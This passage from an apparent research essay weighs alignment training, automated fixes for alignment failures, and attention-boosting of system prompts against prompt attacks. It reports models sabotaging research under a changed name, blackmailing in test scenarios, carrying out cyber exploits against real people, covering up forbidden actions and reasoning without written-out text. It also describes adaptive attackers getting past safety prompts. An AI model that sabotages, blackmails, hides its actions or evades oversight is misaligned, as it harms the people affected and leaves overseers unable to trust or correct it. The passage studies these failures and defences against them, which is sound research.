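In the same work, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario called the AI by a name other than Claude, even though the weights were identical. Kutasov and colleagues take this result, which bears directly on salience, as a sign that part of the model's good behaviour is tied to the Claude character and weakens when the context suggests a different one.

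Training on principles has had more encouraging results. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training fixes for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent trained its target model for about half an hour on one chip. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that the study didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other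 tasks. If half an hour of training can fix a narrow and measurable problem, steering's low compute needs are a weaker reason to choose it, at least for anyone who can train the model.

Trained alignment is still not dependable in the most capable systems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have, among other things, carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to tell from a model's text whether training produced the intended disposition.

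### A boosted prompt against a trained adapter

None of the comparisons in this section gave the system prompt extra attention. Lowet and Kurzeja compared ordinary prompts with trained components over long distances in the context and against attackers who adapt. Zeng, Lee and colleagues compared boosted instructions with trained models, but used short prompts and fixed conflicts. The most direct test of whether boosting can replace training would raise attention to the same written instruction and compare it with a trained adapter, over tens of thousands of tokens and against an attacker who adapts.

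My guess would be that boosting helps more with distance than with the attacker, if the existing results are any guide.

The prompts worked well when they were close to the attack, so restoring their weight might restore much of that protection. The safety prompt has roughly 80 tokens. If all tokens scored equally, 65,536 tokens of filler would leave it about 0.12% of the attention mass, and a boost would have to multiply its odds by about 90 to bring it to 10%. The constitution prompt, with 7,700 tokens, would still have about 10.5%, so SpotLight, with its usual target of 10%, would not boost it. Comparing how fast the two prompts lose effect as filler is added would therefore be an easy first check on whether dilution causes the loss of protection.

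In Qwen3.5-4B a boost could act on only eight layers. That needn't rule it out, because the adapters changed only those same eight layers.

Attackers who revise their attacks are a harder case for boosting. They got past the instruction fairly often even when it was right next to the request, so boosting would have to give it more weight than it gets from being that close. The earlier steering experiments suggest that the model would then start to neglect the user's request.

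A fair test would compare the methods at equal levels of side effects, as Li and colleagues did, and would let the attacker adapt to each defence separately. It should also test repeating the system prompt, without boosting it, just before the user's latest message. If repetition worked as well as boosting, there would be little reason to edit attention.
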